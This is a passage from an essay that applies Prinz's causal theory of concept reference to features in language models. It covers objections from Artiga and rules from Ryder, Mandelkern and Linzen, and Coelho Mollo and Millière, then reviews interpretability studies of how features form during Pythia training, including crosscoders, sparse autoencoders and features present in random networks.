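Artiga supports this by arguing that claims about what would have happened are true because of actual facts. For example, facts about the actual candidates and country make it true that Romney would have become president if Obama had not won the election. Some actual fact should likewise make it true that trees would still cause TREE if they were taller. Prinz does not identify one, so Artiga suspects it is the meaning of TREE. He thinks the objection probably applies to every naturalistic theory that relies on counterfactuals, including Fodor's.

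Prinz can give at least part of an answer. Litmus paper would turn red in lemon juice tomorrow because of its chemistry, and we can explain this without assuming that the color red already means acid. Similarly, trees would still cause TREE if they were slightly taller because they would still match the perceptual representations in the thinker's memory. This explanation does not mention what TREE means, so the objection does not show that covariance must be circular.

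The objection has more force for concepts that people apply by reasoning. A doctor who reads a laboratory report may think of measles because of what she believes about measles, and those beliefs have content. Cain explains that Fodor allows beliefs to connect a concept with its cause, as long as the content of the beliefs is not part of the content of the concept. Anyone who gives this reply would have to describe how the beliefs produce the concept without relying on what the beliefs mean.

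There is another way in which covariance might be circular. The condition covers only the worlds where the thinker has the same concept, so Prinz has to explain what makes a concept in another world the same one. Artiga's 2012 draft gives two examples in which this matters:

- John lost part of his sight in a childhood accident and applies one concept to both oranges and tangerines. An orange happened to cause it. In nearby worlds without the accident, he can tell the fruits apart and only oranges cause the concept. Prinz's conditions imply that it refers to oranges, but Artiga thinks it should refer to both.
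- John wins the lottery, travels to China instead of Morocco and forms a concept of an exotic fruit he finds there. In nearby worlds he does not win, goes to Morocco and forms a concept of a different fruit. The Chinese fruit does not cause his concept in those worlds, so it seems to fail the covariance condition.

Prinz could reply that John has different concepts in the other worlds, so what happens there is irrelevant. But he cannot say that the concepts differ because they refer to different things, since that would be circular. Artiga also doubts that they must differ in their role in John's reasoning and behavior. Even the John who never had the accident might sometimes mistake a tangerine for an orange, so he too would be disposed to apply his concept to both.

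But an occasional mistake is different from being unable to tell two fruits apart. Prinz can also distinguish concepts by what they detect, and he can describe what they detect without mentioning reference. If the Chinese and Moroccan fruits look different, John's representations of them are different proxytypes. A representation that responds equally to oranges and tangerines also differs from one that normally responds only to oranges.

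However, this reply makes the covariance condition less informative. If any real change in what a representation detects makes it a different concept, the condition covers only worlds where the representation detects much the same things as it does in the actual world. Considering those worlds then adds little to a description of what the representation responds to in this one.

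## What could count as the first cause of a network feature

Suppose a small language model, trained only on text, has a feature for dogs. The feature activates on "The puppy tugged at its leash" and on a vet's advice about spaniels, but not on a recipe for hot dogs. A crosscoder first detects it in the checkpoint saved after 3,000 training steps. Real features are often messier. To apply Prinz's theory, we have to find the feature's incipient cause and ask whether things of the same kind also activate the feature in a lawlike way.

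### Activation and formation

For a child who sees her first dog, it hardly matters whether the incipient cause is what caused the concept's first tokening or what caused the concept to form. In a network the two are different, because at each training step the model processes a batch of passages with its existing weights, and the training program changes the weights only afterwards. Earlier passages have therefore already shaped the network by the time a passage activates the dog feature.

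If the first tokening determines the incipient cause, that cause depends on the order of the passages. The first passage to activate the feature strongly might be about wolves, and the feature's incipient cause would then be wolves, even though passages about dogs contributed most to forming it. There may also be no single first passage. All the passages in a training step are processed with the same weights, so twenty of them could activate a new feature at once.

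Formation is a better candidate, but it has no sharp date either. The feature's direction exists before training starts, and training changes which inputs produce activity along it. Even an untrained network may respond weakly to some of the right inputs, and each update slightly strengthens or weakens that response. A researcher might date the dog feature to step 900 using a low threshold, or to step 2,800 using a high one.

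Prinz had trouble with the case of a child who sees several animals before she has a DOG concept. The problem is much greater for a language model, since a Pythia model processes about 2.1 billion tokens between steps 2,000 and 3,000. It seems more accurate to treat all the updates that helped build a feature as causes of its formation, which makes the "first" cause a period of training rather than an event. Prinz similarly allowed deferential concepts to have several incipient causes.

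### From dogs to a change in the weights

The causal chain behind the feature runs from dogs to the experience of the people who write about them, then to the tokens of the training text, and finally to the weights.

Suppose a training passage contains "The dog barked", and after "The dog" the model gives "barked" a probability of 0.02. In the usual method of training, the error for each token is the probability the model gave it minus the probability it should have had, which is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for the others. The error for "barked" is 0.02 − 1 = −0.98, so the program changes the weights to raise its score. If the model gave "was" a probability of 0.10, its error is +0.10, and the program lowers its score a little. To make these changes, the program works backwards through the layers to find how each weight affected the errors, and adjusts each weight accordingly.

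One such change has very little effect. But if the same pattern of internal activity would help the model predict "barked" in one passage, "leash" in another and "vet" in a third, all three passages change the weights in a similar direction. Over many passages these changes add up to a feature, while the effects of accidental word combinations tend to cancel out. Token statistics cause features in this sense, though strictly speaking the individual passages change the weights, and the statistics describe what those passages have in common.

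The calculation uses only the current weights, the preceding tokens and the actual next token, so dogs can affect it only by affecting which tokens appear in the text. For example, "barked" follows "dog" more often than "meowed" does, largely because dogs bark. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) say that training text bears the "imprint" of the world. One of their examples is a finding by Abdou and colleagues that language models that were never shown a color arrange color words internally in a way that partly matches a map of colors based on human perception. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that such a match cannot establish reference by itself, because it is always easy to find some mapping between two sets of things.

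Token statistics and kinds of thing in the world can therefore both be causes of a feature. Dogs are among the causes of the statistics, along with grammar, idioms such as "raining cats and dogs" and the habits of writers, who rarely mention that a dog has four legs but are more likely to mention that one has three. A feature for dragons could form in the same way, from passages about fire, scales and hoards of gold, but dragons can't be among its causes because they have never existed.

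What a new feature responds to is a separate question from what caused it. The feature might activate on the token "dog" wherever it occurs, or on passages about dogs whatever words they use. In either case, dogs, writers and tokens all contributed to the feature, so tests on a checkpoint cannot determine which of them it is about.

### Varying the text and the world separately

A natural way to choose between dogs and text about dogs as the cause of a feature is to change one while holding the other fixed. Suppose there were no dogs, but an elaborate hoax had produced exactly the same training text. If training started from the same weights and ran in the same way, every update would be the same, and the model would end up with the same feature. If dogs did exist but someone removed every passage about them before training, the feature would not form, so in both cases whether it forms depends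 on the text.

Prinz can deny that the feature is about text, because his covariance condition covers only nearby worlds, and a world with a vast literature on dogs but no dogs is far from ours. In nearby worlds where dogs are different, the text about them is different too. If dogs had never barked, for example, people would have written other things about them, and the model would have learned other things.

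The covariance condition also concerns what activates the feature once it exists. When someone whose dog is limping types a question about it, the dog is one of the causes of the feature's activity. Most dogs never cause the feature to activate, just as most dogs never meet a given child. For the child, "dogs cause DOG" has to mean that a dog would trigger her concept if she came across it, and for the model it could mean that a dog would activate the feature if somebody described it in text. The feature will activate just as strongly for a dog in a novel, but Prinz's condition allows a concept to have other causes.

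On this reading, dogs meet both of Prinz's conditions. So do passages about dogs, because they helped form the feature and they activate it in all nearby worlds. We therefore can't use the conditions to choose between dogs and passages about dogs, just as we couldn't use them to choose between the dog and the retinal image.

The test of varying one thing at a time gives the same result for a child who learns about dogs by sight. She would form the same concept in a world without dogs if a perfect display produced the same retinal images, and she would not form it in a world with dogs if she wore a blindfold. Anyone who takes the test to show that the model's feature refers to text should therefore accept that the child's concept refers to retinal images, or point to a relevant difference between the two cases.

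One difference is that the child, like Dretske's kangaroo rat, can detect a thing in more than one way. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone could still ask why her concept is not about a complicated function of all the intermediate causes together.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a thought experiment that makes richer senses seem less decisive. They imagine an implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person perceives and every movement she makes. Millions of people have one from birth, and a neural network learns to predict the next few seconds of their recordings. The network would have far more information about dogs than a language model has, but all of it would come from other people's encounters with dogs. Either the network's states can be about dogs without direct contact, or adding sights and sounds to a language model's training data will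 not be enough to make its states about dogs.

A second difference is that text, unlike a retinal image, comes from people who already have concepts of dogs. This may favor the model. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as a further link in such a chain of testimony. However, someone who reads about uranium has usually handled other metals and can build on that experience, while a language model depends on testimony for everything. In a later summary of their argument, they accept that this is a substantial difference from the biological case.

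### If people wrote about dogs in other words

Prinz's test for concepts of kinds is whether dogs would still cause DOG if they looked different. The test was supposed to help with the problem of the retinal image. A language model doesn't see dogs, so the nearest equivalent to how they look is how people write about them. The corresponding test is whether dogs would still cause the model's dog feature if people called them "blicks".

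If the change comes after training has ended, the model will not have learned the new word. The feature might still activate on "The blick barked and pulled at its leash", because of "barked" and "leash", which would show that it is not tied to a single token. But if people replaced all their words for dogs and what dogs do, the feature would probably not respond. It would then fail Prinz's test for a concept of a kind and be more like a concept of an appearance, although the "appearance" would be a wide range of wordings.

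A frozen model may do slightly better than this. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss in-context learning, in which a model learns a new task from its input text without any change to its weights. A researcher could start a passage by saying that "blick" is a new word for dogs, then check whether the dog feature activates on "blick".

The result is different if people had always written "blick" for "dog" and the model had learned from that text. Replacing one token with another throughout the training text leaves the patterns around it intact, so training should produce a dog feature that activates on "blick", and dogs would still be its cause.

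But it is unclear whether a feature that detects "blick" would be the same feature. Prinz identifies a proxytype by what it detects. By that standard, the two features are different, and the original is tied to its wording. If we identify a feature by the predictions it helps the model make, the two could count as the same, and the original would then pass the test.

This is harder to settle because Artiga words the two tests differently. The test for kinds is about what would happen if Xs looked different, and the test for appearances is about what would happen if they had *always* looked different. If the first applies to the frozen model and the second to the retrained one, the dog feature could fail both and be a concept of neither a kind nor an appearance. People are somewhere between the two models. If all dogs changed overnight, a child might not recognize the first one she saw, but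 she would soon learn to, and we would naturally say she still had the same concept. A model could also learn to recognize the changed dogs if its training resumed.

### Rules for choosing the link

Prinz's conditions and tests do not determine whether a feature is about dogs or text, so a theory of what features are about needs another rule. The philosopher Dan Ryder offers one in his SINBAD theory of the brain's cortex, which he developed in his 2002 dissertation, *Neurosemantics*, and published in 2004. The theory concerns cells that become tuned to signals that occur together. Such signals usually occur together for a reason. The properties of water go together because of its chemical structure, and those of cats because cats share an evolutionary history. Ryder calls such a thing a source of correlation. In his theory, a cell has the function of corresponding to whichever source was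 responsible for its tuning.

This rule applies easily to the dog feature. "Barked", "leash", "puppy" and "vet" occur in the same passages, and the obvious explanation is that they all relate to dogs. So dogs are the source of the correlation, and the feature is about dogs, not words. But if a feature helps to predict plural verbs after plural nouns, the source is a rule of English grammar, and the feature is about language. Under this rule, what a feature is about depends on why certain tokens occur together.

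An opponent could reply that the source is writers' beliefs about dogs rather than dogs themselves, since the beliefs are closer to the text. Those beliefs explain why one writer uses "leash" and "vet" together, but they explain less well why thousands of writers who have never met do the same. The writers partly learned from one another, but a large part of the explanation is that they have all met dogs. For dragons there is only the shared tradition, so Ryder's rule would presumably make a dragon feature about a tradition of stories, which is not quite what we mean by "dragon".

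Unlike Prinz's rule, Ryder's counts everything that tuned the cell, not only what came first. It would therefore let John's alligator concept come to refer to crocodiles if crocodiles had retuned it. It also suits a network, where no single passage creates a feature. But Ryder relies on the function that evolution gave the cortex, and a language model has no such function. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, argues that the theory can explain misrepresentation without functions of this kind. If he is right, the theory is easier to apply to networks.

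A second rule relies on the history of words rather than on tuning. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student, Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats this, he makes a false claim about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants left tracks in the sand that looked like the same sentence, the tracks would not be about anybody. The difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano.

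Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model may be in Luke's position, because its input is strings that people have a history of using to refer, rather than bare symbols. They compare it to Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, with a screen of text as his only contact with the world. If Izzy learned to converse through the screen, most people would accept that his words refer to things outside the chamber, even though he has never seen them.

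They do not claim to have proved that a model's words refer. That depends on whether the model belongs to the speech community, which might require at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does. They leave this question open but warn against demanding more of models than of children. On the opposing side, *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* treats intentions as decisive. It argues that only a speaker's intentions can select one of the many possible interpretations of an expression, and that language models have no such intentions. As a naturalist, Prinz could not use intentions to settle the matter either way.

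Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their argument is about the words a model produces, not the features inside it. The word "dog" has a history that leads back to dogs. The dog feature also responds to "puppy" and "leash", and no community has ever used the feature to refer to anything. We could let the feature inherit its reference from the word it responds to most strongly, but then how it formed would make no difference to what it refers to, just as Luke's false belief makes no difference to whom he is writing about. A random network also sometimes produces the token "dog" by chance, much as the ants produce their tracks, so the model would have to join the community at some point in training. It is hard to see why that would happen at one step and not another. Dretske had the same problem with the end of the learning period.

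Coelho Mollo and Millière's rule does apply to internal states. In its final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) requires a state to carry information about something in the world and to have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. The dog feature seems to meet the first condition, since it activates on text that people mostly produce because of dogs. It is harder to tell whether it meets the second. Training kept the feature because it improved token prediction, but the feature may have done this by carrying information about dogs or merely by carrying information about which words go together.

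Their main answer relies on fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which developers adjust a model to give helpful and accurate answers, often using people's rankings of its answers. If a feature survives fine-tuning because it helps the model give true answers about dogs, then its success depends on dogs and not only on text. One could object that the people ranking answers reward whatever they believe to be true, so a model that shared their mistakes would do just as well.

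The more important problem for the origin of features is that fine-tuning comes too late. The dog feature formed around step 3,000 of text-prediction training, and the Pythia models never had this kind of fine-tuning. A feature that gained a function later would be like John's concept after years among crocodiles. Under Prinz's theory, that later history cannot change what either refers to.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also think, more tentatively, that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Their clearest case is a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game. Such models can develop internal states that track the board position, since it determines which moves are legal. Dogs determine what people write much less strictly. Coelho Mollo and Millière also point out that if a model's states do have content, it may not match any human concept. The invented feature might track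 something we have no word for, such as household animals that people walk, and we would call it a dog feature because we noticed dogs in the passages.

### What to ask about real features

For a real feature, the best starting point is what it responds to when it is new. The informative passages use the word "dog" without being about dogs, such as a recipe for hot dogs, or are about dogs without using the word, such as a story about a terrier.

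What made the feature form is a separate question. Checkpoints can show that the feature appeared after the model learned how often certain tokens occur together, but not that this learning caused it. Changing the training text, retraining the model and checking whether the feature still forms gives stronger evidence. This identifies which properties of the text were needed, but not whether the feature is about dogs, which helped give the text those properties. That depends on which rule we accept, and under Ryder's rule it also depends on why the tokens occur together.

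We also have to ask whether the method could have given a different answer. If researchers look only for features that match single words, they will not find one that responds to dogs under many descriptions. If a crosscoder misses a weak early version of a feature, the feature will seem to form later than it did, and perhaps to respond at first to a different range of inputs. And if the saved checkpoints are a thousand steps apart, a feature could broaden from responding to one token to responding to a whole topic between checkpoints, leaving no record of the change.

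## Pythia's early training: word frequencies before features

Early in training, a language model's predictions come to depend mostly on how common each token is. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, found this in four small models. One was a version of GPT-2, which, like Pythia, predicts each token from the tokens before it. Another was a version of BERT, which predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides. The other two were LSTMs, an older design that takes in text one token at a time.

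Chang and Bergen measured each model's surprisal at 611 words that young children commonly learn. Surprisal is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually occurred. A probability of 1/2 gives a surprisal of 1, and random guessing gave about 14.9. At about 200 points in training, they averaged the surprisal over up to 512 occurrences of each word. Early on, the surprisal of many words moved toward the value it would have if the model predicted only from overall word frequencies, even where this made the predictions worse. For example, "lollipop" is so rare that predicting from frequency gives it a lower probability than random guessing does, but its surprisal still moved toward the frequency value.

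They then compared each model's predictions for all tokens with several reference distributions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If R(w) is the reference probability of a token w and P(w) is the model's, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of R(w) log₂ [R(w)/P(w)]. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. All four models approached the frequencies of single tokens and then moved away from them, while continuing to approach the frequencies of token pairs, such as how often "barked" follows "dog". Later they moved away from those too. The models kept improving after they had moved away from single-token frequencies, so the early match with those frequencies is not just a side effect of better prediction.

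The way training changes the weights helps to explain this order. Averaged over many positions, the error for "the" is the average probability the model gives it minus the proportion of positions where it comes next. If "the" makes up 5% of the text and the untrained model gives it almost no probability, the average error is close to −0.05. Raising its score helps after almost any text, so corrections from different passages add up quickly, whereas far fewer passages contribute to raising the score of "barked" after "dog".

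Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, extended the finding to 1,418 checkpoints, including Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. They compared the models' predictions with the frequencies of sequences of one to five words, and the match peaked later in training for longer sequences. They also used word vectors from another program to measure how similar each word was to its context. Similarity began to affect predictions within the first 10 to 100 steps, even after they accounted for the frequencies of single words and five-word sequences. But these vectors are themselves learned from which words occur near one another. The result therefore suggests that models use looser patterns of co-occurrence early on, but not that they respond to kinds of thing in the world.

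Chang and Bergen's comparison of language models with children bears more directly on worldly kinds. Children tend to learn words for concrete things earlier, and their first words include "ball" and "dog". The models' first words included "a", "and" and "for", and how concrete a word was had no significant effect on when they learned it. Word frequency alone accounted for over 90% of the variation in when the models learned words, and about 1% in children. We would expect this of a learner that has only text. But these results concern when words become predictable, which may not be when a feature forms.

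### How a crosscoder dates features

Ge and colleagues studied the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, which have 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. They used all 20 public checkpoints from before step 10,000 and 12 later ones.

Let x be a token in a passage and aₜ(x) the network's activity on it at checkpoint t. The crosscoder computes:

z(x) = E₁a₁(x) + E₂a₂(x) + … + E₃₂a₃₂(x) + b

f(x) = σ(z(x))

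âₜ(x) = Dₜf(x) + cₜ

The first line combines the activity of all 32 checkpoints, using a separate matrix Eₜ for each. The function σ sets weak values to zero, which leaves f(x), a list with one activation for each feature. The last line reconstructs the activity at checkpoint t, using that checkpoint's matrix Dₜ. The terms b and cₜ are constants that the crosscoder learns.

Each feature i has a direction dᵢₜ, a column of Dₜ, at each checkpoint t. Training minimizes the squared difference between aₜ(x) and âₜ(x), summed over the checkpoints, plus a penalty that grows with fᵢ(x) × ‖dᵢₜ‖, where ‖dᵢₜ‖ is the direction's length. This penalty keeps a feature's direction very short at checkpoints before the feature exists, so Ge and colleagues date a feature by when its direction grows longer.

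They checked this measure with probes, simple classifiers trained on the activity of one checkpoint at a time. Each probe had to predict whether a given crosscoder feature was active. A probe's error tended to be smaller when the feature's direction at that checkpoint was longer, with an average correlation of −0.867 between error and length.

Some features were present in the random network before training. Most of the others, which Ge and colleagues call emergent features, began to form around step 1,000. This timing is approximate because Pythia has no public checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, and the model processes about a billion tokens in that interval.

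Some emergent features grew abruptly and others gradually, and most lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Around step 1,000, the features' directions turned sharply, ending up nearly perpendicular to their earlier ones. If a feature were identified by a fixed direction, almost every feature in the later network would therefore count as new at that point.

The pattern also appeared in two Pythia-160M models that started from different random weights and in a GPT-2 model. In the GPT-2 model, emergent features also began to rise around step 1,000, although such models process only about a quarter as much text per step as Pythia. This suggests that the timing depends more on the number of updates than on the amount of text.

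### Simple and complex features

To find out whether simpler features form earlier, Ge and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme across varied contexts). It based each rating on the ten passages that activated the feature most. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

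They also used simple rules to find three types of feature in Pythia-6.9B:

- A previous-token feature activates on whatever follows a particular token, such as any word after "very". These mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000.
- An induction feature activates when a token recurs and helps the model predict what followed it before. If a passage mentions "Anna Petrov" and later "Anna", the feature activates on the second "Anna" and helps to predict "Petrov". These mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.
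- A context-sensitive feature activates on many tokens within a specific kind of passage. These appeared over about the same period as induction features.

The late appearance of context-sensitive features does not show when features for worldly kinds form. The group would include a feature that stayed active throughout passages about dogs, but also a feature for computer code or legal contracts.

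Some late dates may also be wrong because the crosscoder split one feature into several. Ge and colleagues found three features that all activate on long passages with repeated text, each present during a different period of training. After step 2,000, almost every checkpoint had exactly one such feature, but larger dictionaries split it among more entries.

### Do the features affect predictions?

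Ge and colleagues tested whether the features affected the model's behavior. In one task, the text mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", and the model should predict "Mary". In another, the model had to continue a repeated pattern, and in a third, it had to make verbs agree with their subjects.

For each feature, they estimated how much the result would change if the feature's activation changed. When a suitable altered sentence x′ existed, such as one with a different name, the estimate was [fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)] × ∂m/∂fᵢ, where m is the measure of success and ∂m/∂fᵢ is how fast m changes with the feature's activation. They then removed the features with the highest estimates, and separately removed everything except those features.

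Removing a few tens of features was enough to disrupt each task. Keeping only a few tens was usually enough to restore performance, but not in the task about Mary and John, which probably needs many features to work together. These experiments show that the model uses the features at the checkpoints tested, but not what caused the features to form, because they change the network's activity after the features have formed.

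Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, give a reason to separate a feature's presence from its use. They divided a layer's activity into parts and looked for small sets of parts that could either reconstruct the activity or preserve the model's predictions. In Pythia-160M, sets chosen for reconstruction typically kept 75% of the available parts and reduced accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, while sets chosen to preserve predictions kept 23% and reduced it by 1.6 points. A good deal of the activity that a crosscoder has to reconstruct may therefore matter little to predictions. The study cannot show when the first features formed, because its earliest Pythia checkpoint is step 1,000 and it does not follow individual features through training.

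### The statistical and feature learning phases

The training loss falls fastest in the first few hundred steps, before most emergent features exist. Ge and colleagues propose that during these steps the model is in a "statistical learning phase", in which it learns the frequencies of tokens and token pairs, and that a "feature learning phase" follows.

They estimated the true frequencies from 10 million tokens of text and compared them with the frequencies implied by the model's predictions. The KL divergence between the two quickly fell to a low value for both single tokens and pairs. A perfect predictor would also get the overall frequencies right, so this alone does not show that the model relied on them. The training loss is stronger evidence, because at this stage it came close to the entropy of these frequencies. The entropy for pairs is the lowest average loss possible for a model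 that uses only the previous token, so a model near that level has learned little else that helps it predict.

They also measured how much room the features had. At a given checkpoint, they defined the dimensionality of feature i as

‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²

where d̂ᵢ is dᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all features. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others scores 1. Two features with exactly the same direction and length score 1/2 each. The total fell and then rose around the turning point, eventually reaching about 70% of the 768 dimensions in Pythia-160M. Ge and colleagues think that features from the random network were squeezed together to make room for new ones.

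The overall shape of the network's activity also goes through phases, according to *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* by Li, Agrawal and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025). They measured how many directions the last layer's activity effectively uses. Their measure is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of the variation along direction i. It equals 100 if the variation is spread evenly over 100 directions, and 1 if it all lies along one.

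In both Pythia and OLMo, this number fell at first, then grew, and later usually fell again. While the number was growing, Pythia's predictions increasingly matched those of a program that finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. The match peaked near the end of the growth and then leveled off or declined slightly. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came afterwards.

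Li and colleagues describe these links as mainly correlational. Their growth phase may not be the same event as the expansion that Ge and colleagues found, which concerned the directions of features in a middle layer. But the growth phase suggests that the model continues to learn token statistics after it has learned single tokens and pairs. The later peaks that Michaelov and colleagues found for longer sequences support this.

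The name "feature learning phase" could mislead, because a new feature may itself be a way of tracking token statistics. For example, a previous-token feature carries information about the token before the current one, which the model needs to predict the next token from two tokens instead of one.

Forming late is not a sign that a feature is about the world either. Li and colleagues built a very simple model with fewer dimensions than tokens, where some tokens were much more common than others. The common tokens became distinct before the rare ones. A feature for terriers might likewise form later than one for dogs only because "terrier" is a rarer word.

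### What the early phase implies about a single feature

The early learning of frequencies shows how the network as a whole starts, but not how each feature does. Suppose the dog feature first appears at step 3,000. It might respond only to the token "dog" at first and later extend to puppies and leashes, or it might respond to differently worded passages about dogs from the beginning. In either case, the model would have learned the frequencies of tokens and pairs before step 3,000.

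The early phase is also a poor candidate for the feature's incipient cause. It affected which errors remained for later training to correct, so it is part of the feature's causal history, but it is equally part of the history of features for plural nouns and legal contracts. It does not explain why the feature represents what it does, just as the kitchen table where the child first drank water was there when her concept formed but does not explain why the concept is about water.

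### One activation for all the checkpoints

A crosscoder's examples, the passages that activate a feature most strongly, do not show what the feature responded to when it first formed. The activation f(x) combines all 32 checkpoints, 21 of them from step 1,000 or later, so these passages may reflect what the network responds to late in training.

Ge and colleagues' final design allows a feature to be active at one checkpoint and inactive at another. At checkpoint t, feature i has the activation zᵢ(x) if zᵢ(x) × ‖dᵢₜ‖ is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. But zᵢ(x) is the same at every checkpoint. Suppose it is 10 for "My dog is asleep", 8 for "The terrier tugged at its leash" and 1 for a recipe for hot dogs. At step 1,000, the network may have responded more strongly to the recipe than to the terrier sentence, but the crosscoder's zᵢ(x) would still be higher for the terrier sentence. If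 the feature's direction was short at that checkpoint, the threshold might exclude everything except "My dog is asleep", and the new feature would look more selective than it was.

This affects the complexity ratings and the rules for finding types of feature, since both rely on the passages that activate a feature most strongly. A feature that appears at step 1,000 and is classed as a previous-token feature fits that pattern across the checkpoints taken together, but it may not have fit it at step 1,000.

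The probes help to some extent. If a probe does well at an early checkpoint, the network's activity there already distinguishes passages that activate the feature from those that do not. But the probes' labels come from the shared activations, so the probes test for the combined pattern and cannot reveal a different, earlier one.

A better test would be to run new text through the early checkpoint alone and measure activity along that checkpoint's direction for the feature. This would show whether the dog feature responded to hot dogs at step 1,000. However, the crosscoder also used the shared activations to find that direction. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on the early checkpoint would avoid this, but it would bring back the problem of matching features across checkpoints.

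## Features already weakly active before training

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, fitted a separate sparse autoencoder to each of several checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, then matched the features across checkpoints. They studied four layers of each model at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. Some of the longest-lasting features were already weakly active at step 0, when the weights were still random.

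### Matching features by what activates them

Stecher and colleagues recorded the features' activations on the same 20,000 token positions at every checkpoint. They paired the features of consecutive checkpoints to maximize the total correlation between paired activations, and accepted pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. They counted an unmatched feature as born if it was at the later checkpoint and dead if it was at the earlier one. The matching ignores direction, so a feature can rotate and still count as the same feature.

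They divide training into three phases: genesis (up to step 1,000), assembly (up to step 10,000) and refinement (the rest). Features appeared, disappeared and reorganized about 40 times faster during genesis than afterwards, but the network did not gain features overall. The autoencoders for Pythia-160M found 3,327 active features at step 0 and 3,198 at step 1,000, so the new features roughly replaced those of the random network.

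A feature counted as a "carrier" if it was stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Pythia-160M had 51 carriers, 37 of which were present by step 1,000, and Pythia-410M had 49, with 29 present by then. Under the strictest rule, which requires a feature to be present at all six checkpoints, every carrier in the smaller model had formed by step 1,000. The rule guarantees this result because step 1,000 is one of the six checkpoints, though Stecher and colleagues take it as support for early formation. Even the four-checkpoint rule excludes features that formed after step 40,000.

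The carriers matter to the model's predictions. Replacing all of them with their average activations raised the loss of Pythia-160M by 0.90 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 0.57 for similarly broad features that had not lasted as long. Nearly all of the effect came from the 19 carriers that were hardest to interpret, many of which respond to broken characters or fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text. Removing the other 32 raised the loss by only 0.001. Those respond to such things as word endings, legal boilerplate and sentence openers like "Although" and "However", and none of the main groups of carriers resembles a feature for dogs.

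About 31% of the carriers in Pythia-410M were weakly active at step 0, responding to between 0.1% and 1% of token positions. Stecher and colleagues give figures between 35% and 40% for Pythia-160M. They conclude that early training partly amplifies structure that the random weights already contain. They describe their evidence as correlational, and they do not report the comparison needed to show that early activity helped a feature survive, which is between carriers and features that had the same weak activity but disappeared.

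### Text passing through random weights

An untrained model can respond differently to different tokens because it gives each token its own list of random numbers, which stays the same wherever the token occurs. If each list has 768 numbers, two lists are typically almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude. A direction close to the list for "dog" therefore responds strongly to "dog" and very little to most other tokens. The random layers transform the lists and mix in activity from earlier tokens, but they apply the same weights to every "dog", so much of the difference between tokens survives.

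Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted sparse autoencoders to trained Pythia models, to the same models at step 0, and to copies whose weights they had replaced with random values. A language model wrote a description of each feature from examples, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages were the right ones. The descriptions often worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models.

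In a control, each token got a fresh random list every time it occurred. The scores fell almost to chance, which suggests that the features in random networks depend on a token always having the same list. Those features also tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas in trained networks the features of later layers responded to a wider range of tokens.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for meaningful features in untrained versions of three newer models. It found none in two of them. In the third, an unsupervised search found only one, an incoherent group that included "widely", "itched" and "installed". This is compatible with Heap and colleagues' result, because a random network can separate tokens without grouping them by meaning.

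A feature's readability may also come partly from the autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders with some parts kept at or near random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders.

The carriers' early activity is therefore weak evidence that they already had anything like their later content. A carrier that ends up responding to "Although", "Despite" and "However" might have been weakly active at step 0 because its direction happened to lie near the random list for "However". A forerunner of the dog feature might respond to the token "dog", or to an unrelated token that it later stops responding to. It could not yet respond to many different descriptions of dogs, since nothing in the random weights connects "dog" with "puppy".

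The random weights can still have lasting effects. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that when an untrained model with 1.2 billion weights was given random text, its top prediction was the same token for about 10% of the passages, out of a vocabulary of roughly 50,000. A model with different random starting weights favored a different token. Traces of these preferences survived training well enough to distinguish models that differed only in their starting weights. How much survives may depend on the training method. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) found that in image networks, some methods largely erased the effect of the initial weights' scale while others preserved it.

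However, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models with different random starts develop largely consistent representations at similar times. The random start may explain which direction the dog feature lies along, but it probably does not explain why the model has a feature for dogs.

### Following one feature from the random network

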